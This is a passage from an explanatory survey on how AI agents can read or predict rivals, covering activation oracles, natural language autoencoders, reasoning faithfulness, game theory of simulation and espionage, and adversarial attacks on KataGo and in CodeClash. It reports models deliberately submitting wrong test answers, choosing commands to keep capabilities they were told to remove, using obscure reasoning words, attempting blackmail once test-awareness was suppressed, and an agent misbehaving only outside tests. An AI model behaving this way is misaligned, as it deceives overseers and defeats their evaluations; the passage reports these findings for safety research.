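An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and some placeholders. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the target's activations to the oracle's own. If v is the target's activation and h is the oracle's, the new value is h + |h| · v/|v|. Each activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, and the bars denote the arrow's length. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the formula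 rescales the target's arrow, so the target supplies only a direction. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, which took 10 hours of GPU time for a small model and 90 for a larger one. That is little enough computing that an agent with its rival's weights could train an oracle too.

One of their tests used 20 models that hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the oracle identified the hidden instruction the models were following 59% of the time, against 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle. Training an oracle further on the activations of secret-keeping models may not help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that this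 can leave the oracle with blind spots for particular concepts.

The AI developer Anthropic has built tools that describe a model's activations without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the reconstruction is needed because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check the text directly.

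The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction's average squared error to the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. After preliminary training on summaries, the autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4, and by the end of training they scored 0.6 to 0.8.

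To test whether the texts were related to behaviour, the team had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the autoencoder's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. With a strong enough edit, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

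The explanations also contain false details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, an autoencoder might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring points in the text. They therefore read the explanations for themes and repeated claims. This is accurate enough for deciding what to investigate next, but a rival trying to learn an exact price or a password would need more accuracy.

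Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the round trip tests the wrong thing, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, if two people agree that "umbrella" means "I will play paper", one can reconstruct the other's move perfectly from a message about umbrellas. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as a property of each claim, which a good overall reconstruction can't establish.

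Some experimental evidence supports this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a comparison between an ordinary autoencoder and one whose training started from implausible texts. After training, a language model acting as judge rated 7.6% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims as plausible, but only 0.7% of the other's. Training for reconstruction had evidently not removed the implausible claims. The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on how good the judge is.

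Newer methods reduce the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that would fit its text, instead of a single best guess, and reports that invented claims then grow more slowly during training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. This method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and details up to 9.3 points more often.

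Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that a model is poised to say, even if it never says them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to find reasoning that did not appear in a model's output. They also tested the lens by editing internal patterns. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, later reported that noise from some positions in the text had corrupted the averages the lens relies on, and released a version that discards much of that noise.

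Anthropic's interpretability team still has work to do on reading activations. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods for monitoring a model's activations. Anthropic has full access to its own models and can check a reading with other methods. An agent that gets a brief look at a rival's activations has neither advantage, so it should trust its reading less.

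### How far written reasoning reflects what a model does

Reading a model's written reasoning takes much less work than decoding its activations. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produces the model's behaviour. A reader who only wants a forecast doesn't need the reasoning to be faithful, because text that reliably comes before a certain action helps predict that action even if it isn't the cause.

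An agent's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match what it does next. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes findings by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test question in its reasoning, then submitted only five, two of them deliberately wrong. In another, a model correctly worked out which commands would remove its own capabilities, then chose the opposite ones. A rival reading either text would have made the wrong prediction. The models also used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" unusually often and in several senses, which makes their reasoning harder for an outsider to follow.

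Written reasoning can also leave out something that matters. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the autoencoder's text described it as a constructed scenario. The Decoder reports that the autoencoder detected such suspicions in more than 5% of cases in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned them in most of the 16. The size of this gap is uncertain, since autoencoders invent details and nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the detected suspicions became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the readings reflected something real.

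The reasoning can still affect what a model does next. Covert misbehaviour became more common when OpenAI and Apollo removed remarks about being in a test from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks.

The gap may be growing. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who relies on an agent's written reasoning to predict its actions should check how well the two have matched over many past decisions, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. In the price negotiation described earlier, a note that the seller would accept 80 is strong evidence if the seller has always kept to its notes, but much weaker evidence if its final prices often differ from them.

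### When the target changes course

Even an accurate forecast can fail if the target finds out about it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a reader who forecasts paper will play scissors, and a target who learns this will switch to rock. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the simulated AI either can't learn of the simulation or can't react to it.

A forecast stays correct after the target discovers it only if the target has no reason to change its move once it knows how the reader will respond. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a forecast of defection meets this condition because defection is the best response to either action. In rock-paper-scissors, no forecast of a single move meets it. A forecast that the target will play each move with probability one third does, but a reader can't profit from it.

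Tests of AI models face a version of this problem, because the model may notice the test and behave differently. The Decoder reports that while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a blackmail scenario, the Jacobian lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When researchers suppressed these signals, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Anyone who predicted its behavior from the ordinary test could have been too optimistic about what it would do in a situation it took to be real.

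Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about the evaluation itself obeyed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still informative, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

A target may also work out from its results that someone is reading it. A player who chooses moves at random has a 1 in 59,049 chance of losing ten rounds in a row to a rival with no inside information. After such a streak, the player would be sensible to replace the seed, which would make the reader's copy of the generator useless. A reader can make discovery less likely by losing some rounds on purpose, but it then gains less from the reading.

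## Working out who gains from the prediction

A forecast is worth having only if it leads the reader to a better move than it would have made anyway. Kovařík and colleagues give a general formula for the calculation that Alice made about her savings. Let p(b) be the probability that the rival plays b, and let u(a, b) be the reader's payoff when it answers with a. The value of the reading, V, is

V = Σ_b p(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b p(b) · u(a, b)

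Σ_b sums over the rival's possible moves, and max_a takes the reader's best response. As in Alice's case, the first term is the reader's average payoff when it sees the rival's move before choosing, and the second is the best average payoff it can get without seeing that move.

### Readings of a rival that doesn't react

In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin. The reader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. If the rival shows each side with probability 1/2, the reader averages 0 whatever it shows. As in rock-paper-scissors, knowing those probabilities doesn't raise the reader's average, but knowing which side the rival is about to show raises it to 1 per round.

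Now suppose the rival shows heads 80% of the time. A reader who has noticed this can always show heads and earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 a round on average. Seeing each coin in advance would raise that to 1, so reading the rival's memory adds only 0.4. Access to that memory is therefore most useful when the rival's past behaviour does little to predict its next move.

Suppose a forecast in rock-paper-scissors is right with probability q, and that when it is wrong, the other two moves are equally likely. The reader plays the move that beats the predicted one. It wins when the forecast is right, and when the forecast is wrong it draws half the time and loses half the time, so its average payoff is q − (1 − q)/2 = (3q − 1)/2. The reader earns 0.55 a round if the forecast is right 70% of the time, and nothing if it is right a third of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the forecast is right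 less than a third of the time, the reader should play the move that loses to the predicted one, which earns (1 − 3q)/2.

The kind of error matters too. At q = 0.6, the reader earns 0.4 if the errors split evenly, 0.6 if every error ends in a draw and 0.2 if every error ends in a loss. Anyone testing a forecast should therefore record the kinds of errors as well as their number.

A reader may also learn only one fact about the next move. Suppose the rival plays each move with equal probability and the reader can find out only whether the next one is rock. If it is, the reader plays paper and wins a point. If it isn't, the reader plays scissors, which beats paper and draws with scissors, for an average of half a point. The reader therefore averages 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of a point, two thirds of what it would earn by seeing the whole move.

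Alon, Emek and colleagues, in *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, study such leaks in zero-sum games where a player gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let v be the player's chance of success when nothing leaks and both sides play well. An adversary that knows the player's probabilities before choosing one yes-or-no question about the actual move can cut this chance to v² or less. Each further question squares the limit, so a 50% chance falls to at most 25% after one question and about 6% after two.

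A player who is likely to win can remain so even if the adversary learns a little about its choice. Suppose the player hides in one of 100 boxes and the adversary opens one. The player escapes 99% of the time. If the adversary first gets three yes-or-no answers about the player's location, there are eight possible combinations, and it can plan a different box for each, so the player still escapes 92% of the time. Six answers cut this to 36%, and seven are enough to identify the box. Alon and colleagues also find that the order of commitment matters. In some games, the first few answers hardly help if the adversary must fix its questions before the player sets its probabilities and the player knows the questions. Knowing a rival's probabilities can therefore be useful even in a zero-sum game, because it helps an agent decide what else to find out.

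### When the rival knows about the reading

V is never negative, because a reader can always ignore what it has learned. But the formula treats the rival's probabilities as fixed. A rival that knows a reader will see its move may choose a different one, which can leave the reader worse off than if it had no access.

The game of Chicken shows how. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each either swerves or dares. The table lists the reader's payoff first.

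| | Rival swerves | Rival dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Reader dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. Swerving then yields 3 or 1 with equal chance, and driving straight yields 4 or 0, so both average 2.

Suppose one driver can secretly see the other's choice. That driver dares when the rival swerves, scoring 4, and swerves when the rival dares, scoring 1. If the rival makes each choice half the time, the average is 2.5, which is half a point more than the driver would score without seeing the choice.

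Now suppose the rival knows that the reader will see its choice, and can't change it afterward. If the rival commits to swerving, the reader dares and the rival gets 1. If the rival commits to daring, the reader's best response is to swerve and the rival gets 4. The rival therefore dares, and the reader gets 1, which is one point less than it would get without access, because the access lets the rival move first.

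This comparison depends on what would have happened otherwise. Chicken has two more equilibria, in which one driver dares and the other swerves. A driver who would have swerved anyway gets 1 with or without the reading. In the Battle of the Sexes, a known reader can even gain. Two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's favourite and 0 if they end up apart. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they often miss each other and each averages 2/3, whereas a known reader follows the other person and gets 1.

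Kovařík and colleagues also give a game that has only one equilibrium without reading, so there is no doubt about the right comparison.

| | Rival plays left | Rival plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Reader plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the rival whatever the reader does, so if the reader doesn't predict the rival's move, the rival plays left, the reader plays down, and the reader gets 2. If the reader is going to see the move first, the rival can play right. The reader's best response is then up, which gives the rival 2 and the reader 1. Free simulation adds this outcome as a second equilibrium. If someone pays the reader to simulate, this outcome becomes the only equilibrium.

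A promise not to look does little for the reader, because it still gains from looking once the rival has moved. The reader has to give up its access in a way the rival can confirm, or commit to its own move first. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, prove that almost every game allows some small change that gives a player more information and leaves that player worse off, unless the allowed changes are restricted. This doesn't mean that extra information usually hurts.

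A rival may also refuse to play. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) describes a game in which the rival picks one of two options and the reader tries to match it. If they match, the reader gets 4 and the rival loses 1. Otherwise the reader gets 0 and the rival gets 2. The rival can instead stay out, and then both get 0. If the reader can't see the choice, both players choose at random, and the reader averages 2 and the rival 1/2. If the reader always sees the choice, the rival stays out and both get 0.

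Suppose instead that the reader sees the choice with probability r, and that the rival knows r. While the rival plays, the reader averages 2 + 2r and the rival averages 1/2 − 3r/2. The rival's average falls to zero at r = 1/3, and the rival stays out if r is any higher. Ignoring the resources spent on reading, the reader therefore does best with r just under one third, where it averages about 2.67. In this game, a reader with full access would gain by giving up most of it, if it could convince the rival that it had done so.

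### Keeping the reading secret

A reader often has reason to hide its access, since the damage comes from the rival knowing about it. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) summarises a model of industrial espionage by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano. An established firm can build extra capacity to keep a newcomer out, and the newcomer has a spy. If both firms know how accurate the spy is, the established firm benefits from the spying, and more so as the accuracy rises, because it wants the newcomer to find out about capacity built as a deterrent. If only the newcomer knows the accuracy, a more accurate spy helps the newcomer.

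A reader has to limit how often it uses what it learns if it wants to keep its ability secret. In Wang's model, the reader always knows the rival's choice. In each round it either guesses correctly and scores 1, or misses on purpose and scores 0. The rival estimates how likely the reader is to guess correctly, and stops playing for good once that estimate passes a limit.

Suppose the rival starts out as if it had already seen the reader guess right once in four tries, and quits when its estimate of the reader's hit rate exceeds one half. Two hits raise the estimate to 3/6, which is exactly the limit, and a third raises it to 4/7 and ends the game. Instead of taking that third win immediately, a patient reader can win twice and then alternate between missing and winning forever. This is better than three quick wins if the reader values a win in the next round at more than about 62% of a win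 now.

The patient reader thus gives up half its wins in the long run to keep its access secret. The rival in the model watches only the overall estimate, and Wang acknowledges that a more careful rival could find a regular pattern of misses suspicious.

The stakes also affect when an informed player uses what it knows. Wang describes a two-stage game by Lee (2023) in which the informed player acts on its knowledge at once if the first stage is worth a lot, and otherwise imitates an uninformed player and waits for the second stage. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) find a similar tension in a model where a spy listens to a target's messages. Each time the spy holds back, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes the spy more tempted to act boldly.

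### Reading that helps both sides

Reading can help both players when they would otherwise make no deal. Suppose an investor can either trust an agent or walk away, which leaves both with 0. If the agent honours the trust, both get 1. If the agent betrays it, the investor loses 1 and the agent gets 2. Without reading, a trusted agent does better by betraying the investor, so the investor walks away.

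The investor can now pay a cost c to simulate the agent first, and trust it only if the simulated copy cooperates. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the investor's options have the following average payoffs.

| Investor's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 |
| Trust without simulating | p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 |
| Simulate, then decide | p − c |

If the investor sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly in equilibrium, both choices must have the same expected payoff. Setting 2p − 1 equal to p − c gives p = 1 − c, so the investor earns 1 − 2c, which is better than walking away if c is less than 1/2.

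The agent must also be indifferent between its options. Cooperating always earns it 1, while betraying earns it 2 if the investor trusts blindly and 0 if the investor simulates. The two options have the same expected payoff if the investor simulates half the time.

With c = 0.1, for example, the agent betrays 10% of the time, the investor earns 0.8 and the agent earns 1. Simulation catches half the betrayals, so the investor still loses money in one encounter out of twenty. Full cooperation can't last, because an investor who was sure of it would stop paying for simulation, and the agent would then earn more by betraying. The same reasoning applies to Alice's savings. She simulates five times in six and gains $16,250 on average, while the company gains an average of $25,000.

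The investor simulates half the time at any cost c between 0 and 1/2, because that rate depends only on the agent's payoffs, which don't include c. A lower cost makes the agent betray less often, and all of the benefit goes to the investor. The agent therefore has reason to get the cost below 1/2, perhaps by publishing its code, but in this model it gains nothing by lowering the cost further. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of costs where the type of equilibrium changes, the simulating player's strategy stays the same and the other player's shifts in proportion to the cost.

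Simulation doesn't guarantee trust. If the investor expects the agent to betray it every time, it gains nothing by paying to confirm this, so it walks away, as it would without simulation. More generally, any equilibrium in which neither player randomises is still an equilibrium when simulation becomes available, unless someone pays the player who can simulate to do so.

Simulation can benefit both players in other games too. In some games, the simulated agent could bring about an outcome that both players prefer to every equilibrium without simulation, if it could openly commit to a move. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games, except those with certain ties in the payoffs, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before, provided it takes few enough resources. In zero-sum games, simulation never helps the simulated player and never hurts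 the simulator. They also show that, for games in general, it can be computationally very hard to work out whether simulation helps both players. This is much easier when simulation takes few resources and no payoffs coincide, so someone deciding whether to allow simulation in a particular system can often check.

### When reading prevents a deal

Reading can also prevent a deal that would have worked without it. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one person proposes a joint business to another, and each will earn 100 if they go ahead. The second person then locks their profit behind a four-letter password. The first could steal it by guessing the password, for a total payoff of 200, but a wrong guess means jail and a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the second person can safely accept the proposal.

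If the first person can easily simulate the second, the simulation also reveals the password. The second person expects the theft and turns down the business, so both lose 100. Both would prefer simulation to be impractical. In other games, the players do best when simulation takes some effort but is still practical, because one side would refuse to take part if simulation never happened and the other would refuse if it always did.

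A reader that learns less may avoid the password problem. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a reader that learns the rival's probabilities but not what its random choices will be. Such a reader can see that the rival picks its password at random but can't see the password. The paper proves that in some games this weaker reading helps both players while full reading does not.

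But the weaker reading is useless in the simple trust game. The agent can submit a program that cooperates exactly half the time, the lowest rate at which trusting is no worse than walking away. An investor who has simulated this program may as well trust it, but earns nothing on average and can't recover the cost of the simulation. So the investor doesn't simulate, and no deal is made.

The problem eases if the investor can trust the agent partially. In an example from the 2024 paper, full trust gives the investor 20 if the agent cooperates and −100 if it defects, while partial trust gives 10 or −25. If the agent's program cooperates less than about 88% of the time, an investor who reads it will switch to partial trust, which earns the agent less, so the agent has reason to stay at 88%. At that rate, full trust earns the investor about 5.9 on average, enough to cover a small cost of simulation.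 Simulating remains worthwhile because the agent still sometimes submits a program that always defects.

The 2023 results also assume that simulation is always correct, that only one side can simulate the other, that the program the reader simulates is the one it later meets, and that the target cannot tell a simulation from the real game. Games in which both programs read each other work differently, and so do games with noisy observation.

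*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models this last condition with repeated tests. In its simplest example, the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with the same probability. An agent that misbehaves in a test gets nothing, so one that always misbehaves reaches the real decision only when there are no tests, which happens one time in five. If the agent can't recognise a test, always misbehaving beats always behaving well only when the reward for misbehaving in the real decision is more than five times the reward for behaving well.

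Occasional misbehaviour is harder to deter. An agent that always passes faces 1.44 tests on average, so if it adds a small chance of misbehaving, it loses about 1.44 times that chance in good payoffs. The small chance is therefore worthwhile once the payoff from real misbehaviour is more than 2.44 times the payoff from good behaviour.

### Leaked strategies and paid espionage

Economists studied what happens when one player can read another's strategy long before they applied the idea to AI. In *Information leakage forces cooperation*, Matsui (1989) considers two players who play the same game repeatedly. Before they start, there is a small probability that one player's whole strategy leaks to the other, who can then revise their own. Matsui finds that such leaks push the players towards cooperation.

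The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, shows how this can happen. Suppose both players always defect and earn 0 a round. One of them could switch to a strategy that defects in the first round and then cooperates as long as the rival has cooperated in every earlier round. If nothing leaks, the rival doesn't discover this and keeps defecting, so both still earn 0. If the strategy leaks, the rival learns that by cooperating it would lose 1 in the first round and earn 2 in every later round, so it cooperates and both players gain. Since switching can raise a player's payoff and can't lower it, permanent mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

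*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) models a game in which one player can buy noisy information about a strategy the other has already chosen, with a higher price buying better accuracy. Wang points out that the spy gains from what it learns, but that a target that knows about the spying can gain the advantage of moving first by committing to a plan, as the rival does in Chicken.

Solan and Yariv find that when each player has two options, the cost of information determines whether the spy buys any but not how much, except in special cases. This resembles the trust game, where the investor simulates at the same rate whatever the cost. They also find that the spy acts as if its information were certain, even though that information is sometimes wrong.

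Their other main result covers games like one between an established shop and a newcomer. If the newcomer stays out, the shop earns 2 and the newcomer 0. If the newcomer enters, the shop can accommodate it, which gives both 1, or start a price war, which gives the shop 0 and the newcomer −1. Without spying, the newcomer enters and both earn 1, because fighting would hurt the shop too and so its threat to fight isn't believable. Solan and Yariv show that in games of this type, players use espionage only if the outcome would change if the target could commit openly in advance. Here it would, because a shop that was bound to fight would keep the newcomer out.

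If spying is fully accurate and costs c, the shop now has a reason to plan a fight, since a newcomer who reads the plan will stay away. In equilibrium, the shop plans to fight with probability c, and the newcomer reads the plan half the time. Solan and Yariv (1998) found the same kind of split in *Games with Espionage*, an earlier version of the work: when spying is cheap enough, some established firms fight and others accommodate.

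The newcomer earns 1 − 2c in this equilibrium, the same as the investor earns in the trust game. Without the reading, the investor would have earned 0 and the newcomer 1, so the investor gains 1 − 2c from having access and the newcomer loses 2c. The newcomer avoids this loss if the players stay in the original equilibrium, in which the shop never plans to fight and the newcomer has no reason to spy.

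## How much reading a rival has helped in experiments

The formula for the value of a reading assumes that the reader answers with the best possible move. Real agents have to work out that move, and often have to learn from experience what a reading means. Experiments can measure how much they gain from a reading. The most informative ones compare an agent that can read its rival with an otherwise identical agent that can't, since a win alone doesn't show that the reading helped.

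### Football players that could see a rival's activations

Casper and colleagues made this comparison in their 2022 football experiment. Each neural network controlled a team of 11 and chose among 19 actions. The researchers trained 20 targets for 50 million time steps each, half of that time against a scripted opponent and half against another network. In the second half of training they penalised random play, which made the targets more predictable. They then kept the targets fixed while training the attackers against them.

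The blind attackers saw only the pitch. The others also saw the target's activations, or its action probabilities and its estimate of its prospects, or all three. Each attacker trained for 50 million steps.

Every kind of access helped. The attackers that saw activations did best, scoring as well after 5 million steps as the blind attackers did after 50 million. If seeing the activations made no difference, a lead as large as theirs would occur by chance in at most about one experiment in 50,000. For the attackers that saw only the probabilities and the estimate, the figure is about six in 1,000.

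Some of this gain probably came from easier training rather than better forecasts. In football one team's gain roughly equals the other's loss, so the target's estimate of its own prospects, with the sign reversed, is a good estimate of the attacker's. An attacker that receives this number doesn't have to learn it from match results. The attackers also kept their access during matches, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have played without it once trained.

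The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the GPT-2 experiment, every attacker could alter the model's activations to make it write toxic text, but only half could read the activations first. The nine that could read them were ahead after 90,000 training steps, but the other nine had caught up by 150,000. Casper and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot against attackers to make it cope better with disturbances. Letting the attackers read the robot's internal state made no clear difference to the result.

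### Attacks on a Go program

An attacker can also use a rival's network without seeing inside it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo then searches possible continuations. The researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

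The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see what it suggested, but they couldn't read its weights. When their search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, they used the network to predict KataGo's move instead of assuming that it would play as they did.

The first successful attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, after training with 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It did much worse once KataGo searched, because the network's first suggestion no longer predicted KataGo's move well. When KataGo used 8 visits a move, the attacker won 15% of games by relying on that first suggestion and 88% by simulating KataGo's search as well. The attacker was otherwise the same, so the gain came from better prediction. But simulating the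 search multiplies the attacker's computing by the number of visits KataGo uses, so it soon becomes impractical.

The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained another attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Full simulation did not improve this attacker's results against KataGo at up to 128 visits, because it already won so often with the rough forecast.

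This attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against. In those games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so its predictions were often wrong.

A human could apply the weakness more widely than the attacker could. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same person also beat Leela Zero. The attacker used KataGo's network to find the weakness, but others could then exploit it without access to the network. Restricting access after such a discovery may therefore be too late.

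Wang and colleagues did not train an attacker without any access to KataGo's network, so their results don't show how much harder the search would have been without it. Other work suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed while seeing very little. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained attackers in simulated team contests, such as a chase between predators and prey. The attackers saw only part of the game and nothing of their victims' internals, but still learned to exploit those victims. They could, however, practise against the same unchanging victims throughout. Unlimited practice against a fixed rival can reveal a great deal about it, and a list of what agents can read of each other would miss this kind of access.

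### How KataGo's defences have held up

In December 2022 KataGo's developers set a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

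In a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own extra practice, which by then had gone on for longer. The second was nine rounds of training, each against a new attacker that had looked for KataGo's weaknesses. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weaknesses. New attackers beat all three. The table gives some of their win rates against the first two defences.

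| Defended program | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network, with extra practice | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, with extra practice | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network, with extra practice | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
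| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Most of the other attacks are variants of the ring. KataGo's developer said so of both the vision transformer's defeat and the separately trained attacker in the table's last row, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network that has learned to handle one can still lose to another.

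More search makes KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits won 27% at 65,536 visits. The attackers also needed much less compute than their victims. The gift attacker used 6% of the compute that went into its victim, and the attacker in the last row used less than 5%.

KataGo can therefore learn to stop a particular attacker, but these defences failed when the attacker kept training against the defended program. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results may not hold for a current version. Ma and colleagues also found that retraining victims against known attacks wasn't enough. They suggest updating agents regularly and using more varied policies, which would give an attacker less time to train against any one fixed target.

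### Language models that could read each other's code

The Go attackers found KataGo's weaknesses by training against it. A language model might find a weakness faster by reading its rival's source code and reasoning about it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CodeClash*, where language models write programs that play games such as Core War and poker. A tournament between two models has 15 rounds. Before each round, a model can take up to 30 steps to revise its program, and after the round it receives detailed records of the games. Models normally can't see each other's code.

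In one additional test, three models also received their rival's code from the previous round. Each pair of models played 10 tournaments. The game is Core War in the paper's main text but Halite, another of the benchmark's strategy games, in the appendix.

| Model | Rounds won with code hidden | Rounds won with code visible | Change in percentage points | Rounds in which it looked at the rival's code |
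|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

GPT-5 inspected its rival's code least often, in about two rounds of each tournament, and was the only model whose win rate rose. Yang and colleagues conclude that frequent inspection doesn't necessarily bring an advantage. The results support that conclusion but don't show that inspection does harm, because two rounds may have been enough for GPT-5. The models in CodeClash remember nothing from one round to the next except what they write into their files, but a model that has saved a good note about its rival has less reason to look again.

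The copies were also one round out of date. Claude Sonnet models usually changed more than 400 lines of code in a round, so a rival that studied the previous round's version could have prepared for a program that was no longer in use.

All three models had access to their rivals' code. Because one model's win is another's loss, their average win rate stays at 50%, apart from draws, however useful the code is. The table can therefore show only which models gained relative to the others, and it would show no change if all three had become equally good at countering their rivals. A change as small as Claude's could also easily be chance, since each model played only 20 tournaments in this test and the rounds within a tournament aren't independent, because the models keep building on the same programs.

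The main tournaments, in which code was hidden, suggest why the models didn't gain more from reading a rival's code. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the models' work and checked its judgements against those of three of the researchers. In more than 65% of its rounds, each model other than the two Claude Sonnet models made changes that nothing it had seen could justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, but in more than 17% of rounds it explained a loss in a way the records didn't support. Often a model had read only the first lines of a record, stopping well before the decisive moment. Models that misread records of their own defeats may also misread a rival's code.

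### Counter-programs against a fixed rival

Rahmani and colleagues ran a cleaner test as part of RevengeBench. In their main experiment, models rebuilt hidden programs from how those programs played. GPT-5.5 closed 83% of the gap in behaviour, compared with 72% for GPT-5, though it also had more capable coding software and more time to reason. The researchers then tested whether a rebuilt program was good enough to help someone beat the original.

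Five models acted as challengers and wrote programs to beat 20 fixed targets, five in each of four games. Each challenger had five rounds of 30 matches to improve its program, and it saw the results of each round before revising. In one version of the test, it knew only the rules of the game. In another, it also had a reconstruction of the target's code, and in a third it had the target's actual code. Only the challenger could read or adapt, so any difference in results between the versions should come from the code it received.

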